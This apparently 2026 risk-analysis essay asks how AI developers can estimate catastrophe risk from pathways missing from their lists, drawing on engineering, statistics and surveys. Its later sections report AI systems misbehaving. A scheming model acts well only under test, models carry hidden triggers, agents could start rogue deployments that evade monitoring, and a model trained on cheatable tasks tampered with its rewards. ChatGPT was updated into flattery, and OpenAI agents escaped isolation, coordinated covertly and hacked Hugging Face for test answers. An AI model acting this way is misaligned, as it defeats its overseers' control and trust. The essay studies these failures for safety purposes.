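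A second study found the same result, and also found that people who saw a shortened tree thought the car was less likely overall to fail to start. This error is more worrying for anyone judging total risk, because leaving out causes made the danger seem smaller. *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) reports that when people were asked directly how complete the tree was, they gave about the same answer whether or not half of the causes were missing.

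Fischhoff and colleagues repeated the experiment with car mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average, and found them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still didn't allow fully for what was missing.

Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. People may simply not think of causes they can't see. They may be unsure where a cause belongs, and put it under a named branch when the experimenter would have counted it as "other". Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes. That trust is sensible in ordinary life, and readers of a company's risk report may trust its list in the same way.

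The students spent only a short time on the task, whereas safety analysts work for months and check one another's lists. But the students' task was easier. They only had to remember things they already knew, such as that a car's ignition can fail, while an analyst of advanced AI may have to think of something that has never happened. And the experimenters could measure the students' error only because they had the full tree, which nobody has for AI.

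Professionals can also be overconfident about problems in their own field. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and none contained it. If the engineers had judged their uncertainty correctly and independently, the chance of this was 1 in 128. Their errors probably weren't independent, since they had similar training, but then asking seven experts was not much better than asking one. A workshop of experts with similar training can have the same problem.

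### What reactor studies included and what went wrong

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was a much more serious attempt at completeness. It cost millions of dollars and used event trees and fault trees to work through accidents at American nuclear plants. It estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

In 1978 a review committee chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's advances but was "certain" that its margins of error were too narrow, though it could not say by how much. It blamed inadequate data, poor statistics and inconsistent treatment of uncertainty. Slovic and colleagues point out that the study set its margins with a procedure known to make people overconfident. In experiments, ranges that were supposed to contain the true value 98% of the time missed it 20% to 50% of the time.

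The first big test of the study's list came a year after the review. In March 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The study had covered this kind of accident. It had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that regulators worried about most, but too few people had acted on that finding.

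By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for a total of about 14,000 years. At the study's estimate of one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation, the expected number was 0.7. There had been at least five, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The comparison is rough, because the study examined two American plants, the Chernobyl reactor had a very different design, and a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. But even counting Fukushima as one accident, the chance of three or more would have been only about 3% if the estimate had been right for all reactors.

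Fukushima's operator, TEPCO, had prepared the plant for a tsunami of about 6 metres, but the one that came was about 14 metres. In 2008 its engineers had calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres was possible, but managers doubted the assumptions and asked for more research instead of building defences. In 1962 the geographer Robert Kates noticed a similar habit among people living on flood plains. As Slovic and colleagues recount, these people seemed to treat the largest flood they had recently experienced as the upper limit on the loss worth worrying about.

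The tsunami also left only one of the plant's 13 emergency diesel generators able to supply power. Spare generators are little help against an event that can disable them all at once. Analysts had usually studied one reactor at a time, so they paid little attention to a crew handling several damaged reactors at once. Waymo's remote assistants had a milder version of this problem during the San Francisco power cut.

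### The space shuttle

For many years, NASA was less interested in such calculations. Early in the Apollo programme, someone calculated the probability of sending astronauts to the Moon and bringing them back safely. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the result was unacceptably low, and it discouraged the agency from further quantitative risk analysis until after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986.

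NASA relied instead on failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers go through a system part by part and ask how each part could fail and what would happen next. This method can produce a very thorough list, but it doesn't produce an overall estimate of risk. NASA's list did include the part that destroyed Challenger, a joint between sections of the booster rocket. More than three years before the accident, NASA had classified the joint as one whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

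The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers gave the lower ones. Feynman observed that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia, which is about one loss per 68 flights.

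The managers were not unusual in being so sure. Slovic and colleagues asked people which of two causes of death was more common, and how confident they were. When people gave odds of at least a million to one that they were right, they were wrong about 10% of the time.

NASA's analysts later re-estimated the risk of past flights using everything they had learned since. By 2011 they put it at about 1 in 10 for the earliest flights and 1 in 90 for the last ones. The shuttle had become safer as engineers corrected the faults that flights and accidents revealed. So even the more pessimistic figure that Feynman heard, 1 in 100, was only about a tenth of the estimated risk in 1981.

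NASA now explicitly allows for such gaps. Its system safety handbook refers to "unknown and underappreciated" risks, meaning scenarios that analysts haven't identified or whose likelihood or severity they have underestimated. Both shuttle accidents involved dangers that people knew about but underestimated. Hot gas had damaged the booster joints on earlier flights, and insulating foam had struck shuttles before a piece of it fatally damaged Columbia. Because the earlier flights had returned safely, the damage came to seem acceptable.

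The handbook advises programmes to leave a margin between the risk they calculate and the risk they will tolerate. Suppose NASA will accept a 1 in 100 chance of losing a spacecraft. If it expects unknown and underappreciated scenarios to carry as much risk as the rest, the calculated risk must be no more than 1 in 200. If it expects them to carry nine times as much, as in the example from 1981, the limit falls to 1 in 1,000. Engineers can choose the margin by comparing the performance of earlier rockets and spacecraft with predictions, but AI developers have hardly any such history.

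## Whether the risk outside the list can be estimated

Unlike NASA, AI developers can't base a margin for unknown scenarios on past performance, so critics suspect that any figure for unlisted pathways is a guess. But people can sometimes estimate how much they haven't seen without knowing what it is. For example, a birdwatcher who is still spotting a new species every hour can be sure that the forest holds more. If a similar method worked for AI, developers could put a limit on the risk from unlisted pathways without describing any of them.

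### Counting the surprises so far

The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known method in 1953, developing an idea of Alan Turing's. The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next event will be of a kind nobody has recorded:

chance of a new kind ≈ *N*₁ / *n*

The chance that the next event will be of a new kind is about *N*₁/*n*, where *n* is the number of events on record and *N*₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once. If a developer has recorded 1,000 incidents, and 60 kinds of incident appear just once, that chance is about 60/1,000, or 6%.

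This works because the next incident is in almost the same position as one picked at random from the record. Of the 1,000 recorded incidents, 60 are the only one of their kind. Each of those 60 would have been new to someone who had seen the other 999, so the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 6%.

The estimate is fairly accurate on average. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), its mean squared error is never more than about 0.618/*n*, which means a typical error of at most 2.5 percentage points for 1,000 incidents. A guarantee is harder to get. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a theorem that, with probability at least 1 − *γ*, the estimate is within

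1/*n* + 2.42 × √(ln(4/*γ*)/*n*)

of the truth. For 1,000 incidents and 95% confidence, this comes to 16 percentage points. The developer with an estimate of 6% could therefore guarantee only that the chance of a new kind is below about 22%.

The estimate also measures only how often new kinds of incident occur, not how much harm they do. Suppose that about 6% of the next 1,000 incidents are of new kinds, and that every incident costs £1,000 except one of a new kind, which costs £100 million. New kinds would then account for 99% of the total cost. A familiar kind of incident can also be at least as dangerous as a new one. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to situations that a system has encountered too rarely to handle reliably.

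Good–Turing assumes that future events come from the same source as those on record. A new AI model, a new use for an old one, or an opponent can suddenly break this assumption. Six per cent might be a good estimate for accidents, but a hacker who knows which attacks a company has already seen could choose a new one every time.

### Knowing when to stop testing

Developers can at least choose a sample that resembles the use they expect. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed a method, related to Good–Turing, for deciding when to stop testing. An ordinary confidence limit is unsuitable because a developer who recalculates it after every test, and stops as soon as it looks low enough, will sometimes stop during a lucky streak. Li and colleagues' limit remains valid however often the developer recalculates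 it.

They explain it in terms of a gambler who bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10%. The gambler starts with £1, gains 5% after every session without a new kind of failure, and loses 45% after every session with one. If the true chance is exactly 10%, the game is fair, because

0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1

In a fair game, the chance of ever turning £1 into £20 is at most one in 20. So if the gambler reaches £20, the developer can be 95% confident that the chance of a new kind of failure has fallen below 10%. That chance won't rise again, because the number of unseen kinds can only fall as testers see more failures.

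A gambler who met no new kinds of failure would need 62 sessions to reach £20. In practice, the first sessions are full of new kinds of failure, so a gambler who bets from the start soon loses nearly everything. Li and colleagues therefore combine the results of many imaginary gamblers, who start at different times and bet different amounts.

They tested the method on records of about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, in which an AI judge had found 538 kinds of failure. It took 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind in the next session was below 10%. A cheap automatic labeller could cut the sessions needing a reliable check to 896, but the developer then had to run 8,943 in all.

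A threshold of ten per cent is useful for coding mistakes but far too high for catastrophes. By the rule of three, a developer would need about three million sessions without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the chance of a failure per session is below one in a million.

Li and colleagues allow the test tasks to differ from real ones, but only in a way the developer can measure. They also require that every true failure has some chance of being checked reliably. A scheming model could violate both conditions. It might behave well whenever it recognised a test but behave differently on the same task in real use, and it might sabotage work in ways that even the most careful reviewer would approve.

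### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Analysts can also ask how likely their own reasoning is to be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from a scientific report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. This is the probability if the report's argument is sound, and the argument might not be. If *X* means that the catastrophe happens and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

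P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

where the vertical bar means "given". In their example, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. The total is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

Suppose an AI developer's analysis gives a risk of one in a million, and there is a 1% chance that the analysis is unsound. The total depends on how dangerous the system would be in that case:

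| Risk if the analysis is unsound | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 2 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | about 101 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | about 1,001 in a million |

The developer can defend the original figure only by showing that a catastrophe would be just as unlikely if the analysis were wrong. More careful work on the listed pathways can't show this, since it affects only the first term.

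The formula does give an upper limit on the total risk. P(*X* | not *A*) can't be more than 1, so the total can't be more than P(*X* | *A*) + P(not *A*), which is just over 1% in the example. If the argument includes the claim that the list is complete enough, this limit also covers unlisted pathways, without anyone having to describe them. But the limit can't be lower than the probability that the argument fails, and someone has to justify that probability.

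Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often careful people make mistakes. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers never need retracting. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. These figures come from other fields, but they make it hard to believe that a long argument about a new technology has only a one in a million chance of containing a serious error.

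An argument can go wrong in its calculations, in its model of the situation, or in the theory behind the model. In 1954, an American nuclear test called Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The designers knew the relevant physics, but their model left out reactions involving lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Lord Kelvin made a deeper mistake when he calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity helps keep the planet warm. A list of AI pathways could likewise be incomplete because the people writing it left out something they already understood, or because they lacked the ideas they would need to think of it.

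The argument behind a risk estimate can be far more likely to contain an error than the estimated catastrophe is to happen. Before the American particle collider RHIC opened, physicists calculated that the risk of its creating a form of matter that would consume the Earth was less than two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

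In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the collider's safety case. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but people could observe only a planet that had survived, however dangerous such collisions were. After correcting for this, they put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. The same flaw could affect arguments that AI is safe because no takeover has happened, since no one would be left to record one that killed everyone.

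Independent arguments can reduce the doubt. A later study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider gave three reasons to think they would be harmless, each of which would still apply if the earlier ones failed. If three independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being unsound, the chance that all three are unsound is one in a million. Anthropic's claims about its models aren't independent in this way, since the company says many of those claims would fail together if the models had strong covert capabilities.

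Ord and colleagues agree that a mistake can generally make a risk look too high as easily as too low, but when an estimate is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. They also consider whether their argument would forbid people to drop a pencil, because nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They answer that there is no plausible way for this to happen, and that not dropping the pencil seems equally likely to cause a disaster. AI developers can't give the same answer, because their own reports describe plausible ways for their systems to contribute to a catastrophe.

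The hardest figure to estimate is the risk if the analysis is unsound. Ord and colleagues admitted that people had very little idea of this figure for the collider. For AI, it depends on why the analysis failed. A model that deceived its testers is probably dangerous, whereas an arithmetic slip is not evidence about a model's intentions. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance of a harmless slip and a 0.5% chance of deception, and a deceptive model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Deception alone then adds 0.05%, or 500 in a million, to the total risk. A developer who estimated the danger from ordinary scientific mistakes would miss nearly all of this.

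### Forecasting from the worst cases so far

Testers can learn more from each test by measuring how close the model came to misbehaving. A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request might comply once if someone sent the same request 10,000 times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They used the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest ones in a much larger set of queries.

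The forecast relies on extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate crash rates from near misses. If *p*(*n*) is the highest elicitation probability expected among *n* queries, Jones and colleagues assume that

−log *p*(*n*) is proportional to *n*^(−*c*)

for some constant *c*, which they estimate from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the worst of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. Ten times as many queries halved the exponent. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of 10⁻², and the worst of 100,000 will succeed one time in ten.

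A behaviour can also be likely to occur even when each query has only a small chance of producing it. If 10,000 people each send one query with a one in 10,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that it occurs at least once is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models from 2024. They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for up to 90,000. For the worst query, 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the most dangerous ones.

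They also gave a model 100,000 different sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were wrong by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points where no instructions in the small test had made the misaligned answer more likely than the other. A developer would most want a forecast in these cases, because the small test has not revealed a problem.

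These are good results for predicting how often a known behaviour will occur. However, testers have to name the behaviour before they can measure its probability. The method can therefore improve the estimate of listed risk by accounting for unseen examples of listed dangers, but it can't estimate the risk from dangers outside the list.

Jones and colleagues also assumed that people would send the same kinds of query after release as in the test, though they acknowledge that real attackers adapt. They tried forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test. Forecasting would be even harder for a model with a hidden trigger. If the model misbehaved only when a query contained a particular phrase, every query without the phrase might have an elicitation probability of practically zero, and a forecast based on the ten highest values would miss the query that contained it.

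### What researchers put under "other"

When there are no events to count, people can ask experts for estimates. In August 2020, Clarke and colleagues sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely each of five named scenarios was to have been the cause. In one, a single hostile system quickly became able to dominate the world. In another, many systems sought influence, and in a third, systems pursued goals that were easy to measure instead of what people wanted. The other two were war and deliberate misuse.

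On average, the researchers gave 25% to "other scenarios", more than to any of the five named scenarios. The median was 20%, compared with 10% to 12.5% for each of those five. Such a share can provide an estimate of the unlisted risk. If the listed scenarios carry a 3% risk and make up 75% of the total, the total risk is 4% and the unlisted risk is 1%.

But the survey's "other" category included scenarios that respondents had already imagined. They described failures of automated infrastructure, a gradual loss of human values and abilities, and unsupervised AI bureaucracies. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin sorted these scenarios into new categories and wrote a story for each. Some respondents described variations on the five named scenarios, which a broader definition would have covered, so part of the 25% came from how narrowly the survey had defined its options.

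The figure could also be too low. People who saw a shortened list of reasons why a car might not start gave far too little weight to "all other problems", and AI researchers may do the same. The list of scenarios was also unlikely to be complete, since researchers had begun to discuss most of them only in the previous four years or so.

The researchers had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more. The survey also took place more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. It records how incomplete researchers thought their scenarios were in 2020, and it can't show what share of the risk lies outside a list that a developer writes today. Its question also concerned the risk before any developer had built safeguards against a particular list. Such safeguards would raise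 the unlisted share of the remaining risk.

### Pricing detailed stories

An organisation could pay some people to keep imagining new catastrophes and others to estimate what each would cost, instead of asking for one figure for everything outside the list. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) makes a proposal of this kind, based on an American terrorism insurance programme. The programme sends insurers a detailed account of an attack that has never happened, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over Atlanta, and asks how much they would lose.

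Under the proposal, an agency would write a story about an AI catastrophe. Independent underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, would then estimate how often such an event might happen and how much damage it would do. The agency would publish the result and start again with a new story.

Carpenter and colleagues describe losses with a Lévy process, a mathematical model in which a running total drifts gradually and sometimes jumps. Each jump is a catastrophe. If catastrophes of type *k* occur at a rate of *λ*ₖ per year and cost *ξ*ₖ on average, the expected loss from jumps is

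*λ*₁*ξ*₁ + *λ*₂*ξ*₂ + *λ*₃*ξ*₃ + …

Suppose underwriters expect one catastrophe to happen once in 1,000 years and cost $20 billion, and another to happen once in 10,000 years and cost $500 billion. The expected losses are $20 million a year from the first and $50 million from the second, or $70 million in total. An analyst who studied only past events and had a 40% chance of noticing each risk would, on average, leave out $42 million of that total.

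Keeping the writers and the underwriters apart lets the writers invent stories without having to defend a probability, and lets the underwriters give a frightening story a very low probability. Details help the underwriters estimate the damage, but they make the frequency harder to interpret. The chance of a bomb at one particular street corner at 11 o'clock on a certain Tuesday is practically zero, so someone has to decide how many similar attacks the story represents.

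The underwriters also have no long record of AI catastrophes to check their estimates against, whereas home insurers find out each year whether they expected too many fires. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated losses but assume that the errors average out to zero. If all the underwriters share a mistaken idea of what AI can do, asking more underwriters won't correct it.

The larger difficulty is the risk that nobody has imagined yet. Carpenter and colleagues divide total risk into observed, imagined and unimagined events, and each new story moves some risk from unimagined to imagined. They don't estimate how much unimagined risk remains, and they leave it out when they compare analysts who speculate with analysts who don't, because neither can see it. This is reasonable if the aim is to show that speculation improves an estimate, but a bound on total risk has to include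 unimagined events. Carpenter and colleagues also warn that people who have estimated the risk from many stories might become overconfident and underestimate what remains.

Their basic model treats catastrophes as independent and equally likely at any moment. They acknowledge that attacks may instead come in bursts after someone discovers a new method, and that misaligned AI systems might prefer actions that people have not imagined. In that case, publishing a story could reduce the risk from the event it describes and increase the risk from other events.

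### When a few events carry most of the harm

Carpenter and colleagues also assume that the average loss from a catastrophe is finite. An average can be finite and still be almost impossible to estimate from experience. Suppose the chance that an incident does more than *z* times the minimum harm is

*z*^(−*β*)

A smaller *β* means a heavier tail. If *β* is above 1, the average harm is *β*/(*β* − 1) times the minimum, and the share of expected harm that comes from the worst 1/*n* of incidents is *n*^(−(*β* − 1)/*β*).

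| *β* | Share of harm from the worst 1 in 1,000 incidents | Share of harm from the worst 1 in a million incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 1% |
| 1.1 | 53% | 28% |

A developer with a record of 1,000 incidents has only about a one in 1,000 chance of having seen any of the worst one in a million. If *β* is 1.1, those worst incidents carry more than a quarter of the expected harm. Nearly every such developer would therefore have none of them on record, and would usually underestimate the average harm.

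The developer also cannot simply estimate *β* from the record and calculate the rest. Even 100 large incidents would determine *β* only to within about 0.2. If the estimate were 1.1, the true value might be 1.3, which gives an average harm of about four times the minimum, or 0.9, for which the formula gives no finite average.

An event can't kill more people than are alive, but the average death toll may still depend mainly on events that reach that limit. Suppose the chance that an accident kills more than *z* people is 1/√*z*, up to a maximum of 8 billion. Half of such accidents would kill fewer than four people, yet the average would be about 179,000 deaths. Half of that average would come from the one accident in about 89,000 that killed everyone. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the true curve for AI, but they show how a long and accurate record of small accidents can leave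 the expected number of deaths almost entirely unknown.

Engineers do better to limit the harm directly where they can, for example by capping an AI system's daily payments, because they then don't need to know how likely larger losses would be without the cap. Nobody has found a comparable limit for an AI takeover, so an estimate of the average harm depends on what the analyst assumes about an event that has never happened.

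## Whether safeguards built for listed pathways stop unlisted ones

Developers may not need to know how much risk lies outside their list if the safeguards they build for listed pathways reduce that risk too. A strong door that a shop installs against burglars also keeps out an angry former employee, even if nobody had thought of him. Carry-over here means the share of unlisted harm that such safeguards stop.

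Suppose that without safeguards, listed pathways carry 8 units of expected harm and unlisted ones carry 2. If the safeguards stop a share *a* of the listed harm and a share *c* of the unlisted harm, the harm that remains is

8(1 − *a*) + 2(1 − *c*)

| Carry-over (*c*) | Harm left if safeguards stop 99% of listed harm | Harm left if they stop 99.9% of listed harm |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.028 |
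| 50% | 1.08 | 1.008 |
| None | 2.08 | 2.008 |

Improving protection against the listed pathways from 99% to 99.9% cuts total risk by more than two thirds if carry-over is 99%, but by only about 7% if carry-over is 50%, and 3% if there is none. Raising carry-over from 50% to 60% would remove 0.2 units of risk, nearly three times as much as that improvement.

A developer that stopped 99% of the listed harm would need a carry-over of 94% to bring the total down to 0.2 units. If the unlisted harm were 5 units instead of 2, the developer would need 97.6%. Anthropic's Claim 7, that its threat modelling was sufficient, therefore requires either high carry-over or very little unlisted harm to begin with.

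### Steps that many routes share

A museum might list three ways to steal a painting: through the roof, with a forged loan letter, or in a laundry van. An alarm behind the frame works against all three, and against a fourth that nobody listed, because every thief has to take the painting off the wall. It doesn't work against a vandal with a knife, who can slash the painting where it hangs.

If a share *s* of the unlisted harm depends on some step, and a safeguard stops a share *e* of attempts at that step, the carry-over (the share of unlisted harm prevented) is *s* × *e*. With *s* at 70% and *e* at 99%, the carry-over is about 69%, and 0.61 of the 2 unlisted units remain. Raising *e* to 99.9% reduces the remainder only to 0.60. The carry-over from this safeguard can't exceed *s*, because the rest of the unlisted harm doesn't depend on that step.

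METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. Many AI pathways could share this step, because a system planning a long campaign against people would probably need a rogue deployment whatever its final aim. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them highly robust against security and monitoring.

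That conclusion counts against many plans, including ones nobody has described. But METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and some kinds of harm don't require a rogue deployment. A model could do poor safety research during its normal work, or cause damage with a single action its operators had permitted.

Safeguards aimed at shared steps may protect better against weapons than against misalignment. Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's use of its eight misalignment pathways, but he is more open to the idea that making biological or chemical weapons involves a fixed set of bottlenecks that people could list and check. However, he points out that a group might have only one bottleneck left, in which case a single conversation with an AI model could help it substantially.

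Unlisted pathways probably share fewer steps with the listed ones than the listed ones share with each other, for two reasons. People often extend a list by varying what is already on it, so the pathways they miss tend to be less similar. An opponent who knows where the safeguards are will also prefer a route that avoids them. So if eight listed pathways all pass through one guarded step, an analyst can't assume that an unlisted ninth does too.

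### Dangers the engineers had already studied

Mowshowitz's objection to Claim 7 uses the idea of a held-out test set from machine learning. Developers often keep some examples out of a system's training and use them afterwards to find out whether it has learned anything general. A pupil who gets full marks on questions she has practised may have learned the subject or only the answers, and new questions would show which.

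In August 2026 Mowshowitz argued that a developer expecting to face advanced AI systems can't take much comfort from having dealt with eight listed dangers. That would be very reassuring only if the eight were a held-out test set and the developer had not thought explicitly about how to handle them. Otherwise they don't represent the situation the developer will face when something unexpected happens.

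The objection that safeguards built for listed pathways may not stop unlisted ones is a good one when each safeguard was fitted to a single pathway. It is weaker when one safeguard works against several. If engineers design a safeguard for one pathway and later find that it also blocks others, those others serve as a small held-out test. One safeguard that blocks eight pathways is therefore better evidence that unlisted pathways would be blocked too than eight safeguards that block one each. A developer could help readers judge this by recording which pathways it had in mind when it designed each safeguard.

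Some safeguards don't depend on a list of pathways. Anthropic's monitors of internal use look for deception, sabotage, weakened security, and attempts to avoid observation, as well as anything that contributes to one of the eight pathways. Mowshowitz would add a category for any conduct that the monitor can't interpret. This could catch an unlisted pathway because it looked odd, but it would also produce many false alarms, and Anthropic's researchers manually review only around 50 records of flagged activity a week.

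### Testing with pathways the engineers have not seen

A developer could measure carry-over directly with held-out pathways:

1. One team receives the list and builds safeguards.
2. A second team, which has no contact with the first, writes pathways that are not on the list.
3. The developer stops changing the safeguards.
4. Testers act out the new pathways in a closed simulation and record the share that the safeguards stop.

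Suppose the second team writes 30 pathways and the safeguards stop all of them. By the rule of three, the developer can be 95% confident that the chance *p* of a pathway like these getting through is at most about 3/30, or 10%. The exact limit is 9.5%, so if every pathway carries the same harm, at most 0.19 of the 2 unlisted units remain, and the total is at most 0.27. Without evidence that the safeguards carry over to unlisted pathways, a cautious reader would have to assume a total of 2.08. If one of the 30 got through, the limit on *p* would rise to about 15%. Showing with the same confidence that the safeguards stop at least 99% of such pathways would take 299 pathways without a miss.

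The guarantee is weaker if the 30 pathways resemble one another. If they are variations on six ideas, the test is closer to six successes out of six, which limits *p* only to 39%. The guarantee is weaker still if a few pathways carry most of the harm. If one unlisted pathway in 20 gets past every safeguard, and these pathways carry 90% of the unlisted harm, 30 pathways chosen at random would include none of them 21% of the time. The developer would then see a perfect result from safeguards that stopped only a tenth of the unlisted harm.

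Each unlisted pathway can also test the safeguards only once. When the engineers learn which pathways got through and fix the gaps, those pathways join the list, so the next test needs new ones.

The test's deepest limitation is that people write it. The second team can think of pathways that the first team missed, but not ones that nobody can imagine. The test therefore measures how well safeguards built for listed pathways stop unlisted ones that people can imagine, and the safeguards may work less well against the rest. A developer could recruit writers from different fields, or ask AI systems for pathways, but someone would still have to recognise each suggestion as dangerous and work out how to simulate it.

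According to Mowshowitz, an outside tester from METR looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring and found several new ones, though none as severe as those the company already knew about. Anthropic's own list of weaknesses was therefore incomplete, but the search gave no sign that the list had missed more serious ones.

### Flattery and insecure code

Real incidents test safeguards without anyone having to imagine the scenario first, so they show how actual safeguards performed when something unlisted happened. They are a biased sample, because people learn only about incidents that somebody notices.

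On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter people and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI said that May that staff had discussed the risk of flattery before, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured it. Some testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the scores looked good and people in a small trial liked the update, so OpenAI went ahead. Users' complaints and the company's checks revealed the problem within about two days, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

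People at OpenAI had foreseen the danger, but no safeguard covered it, and the company's work on catastrophic misuse did not stop it. The failure was easy to notice because it affected ordinary conversations, and OpenAI could reverse it by restoring the previous version. A hidden pathway to catastrophe would be neither easy to notice nor reversible in this way.

Two months earlier, Jan Betley and colleagues had found a stranger failure. They trained GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant gave users code with security flaws without warning them. Afterwards the model also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers to a selected set of open-ended questions about 20% of the time, and some of these answers said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment and said it had surprised them. Their experiment revealed it about six months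 after OpenAI had started letting customers train GPT-4o on their own data.

A filter for hateful or violent text could have passed every training example, because the examples contained only code. By 2026, Anthropic was considering causes of this general kind in its risk reports.

Emergent misalignment suggests that many kinds of bad behaviour can share a cause, which could also help engineers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model trained on 80 real training tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, the model then tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems, tampered with its own rewards and gave dangerous biological advice to please a grader. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

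Someone who listed those behaviours separately might build a safeguard for each. Removing the flawed tasks would reduce them all, and perhaps others that nobody had listed. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped changing its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. But it doesn't think cheating is the only cause of misalignment, and fixing the tasks can't protect against failures with other causes. It also acknowledged that some flawed tasks still escaped its checks.

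### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

Developers had foreseen that a model might try to leave its environment, which is why OpenAI had isolated this one, but they had not expected separate agents to find a way to leave messages for one another and pool what they learned. In its technical report, OpenAI called the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, and said that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

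The agents reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before anyone at OpenAI had connected it with the company's models. An alarm at OpenAI on 19 July led its staff to make the connection the next day, 12 days after the agents reached the internet.

OpenAI could have acted much earlier. An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message system around 26 May, eight weeks before the company understood what was happening. On 27 June a general security alarm led staff to the same activity, but they let the test continue. After another alarm on 5 July they found a serious compromise inside OpenAI, made repairs and resumed testing two days later. The managers responsible for such incidents didn't yet understand why the messages mattered. OpenAI later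 acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

The alarm on 27 June had good carry-over, since an ordinary tool for noticing suspicious network activity detected conduct that nobody had predicted. But an alarm only stops harm if people respond to it, and staff who have no category for what they see may treat it as minor. If an alarm detects 90% of unlisted incidents and staff recognise half of those as serious, its carry-over is at most 45%.

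### Anthropic's unintended internet access

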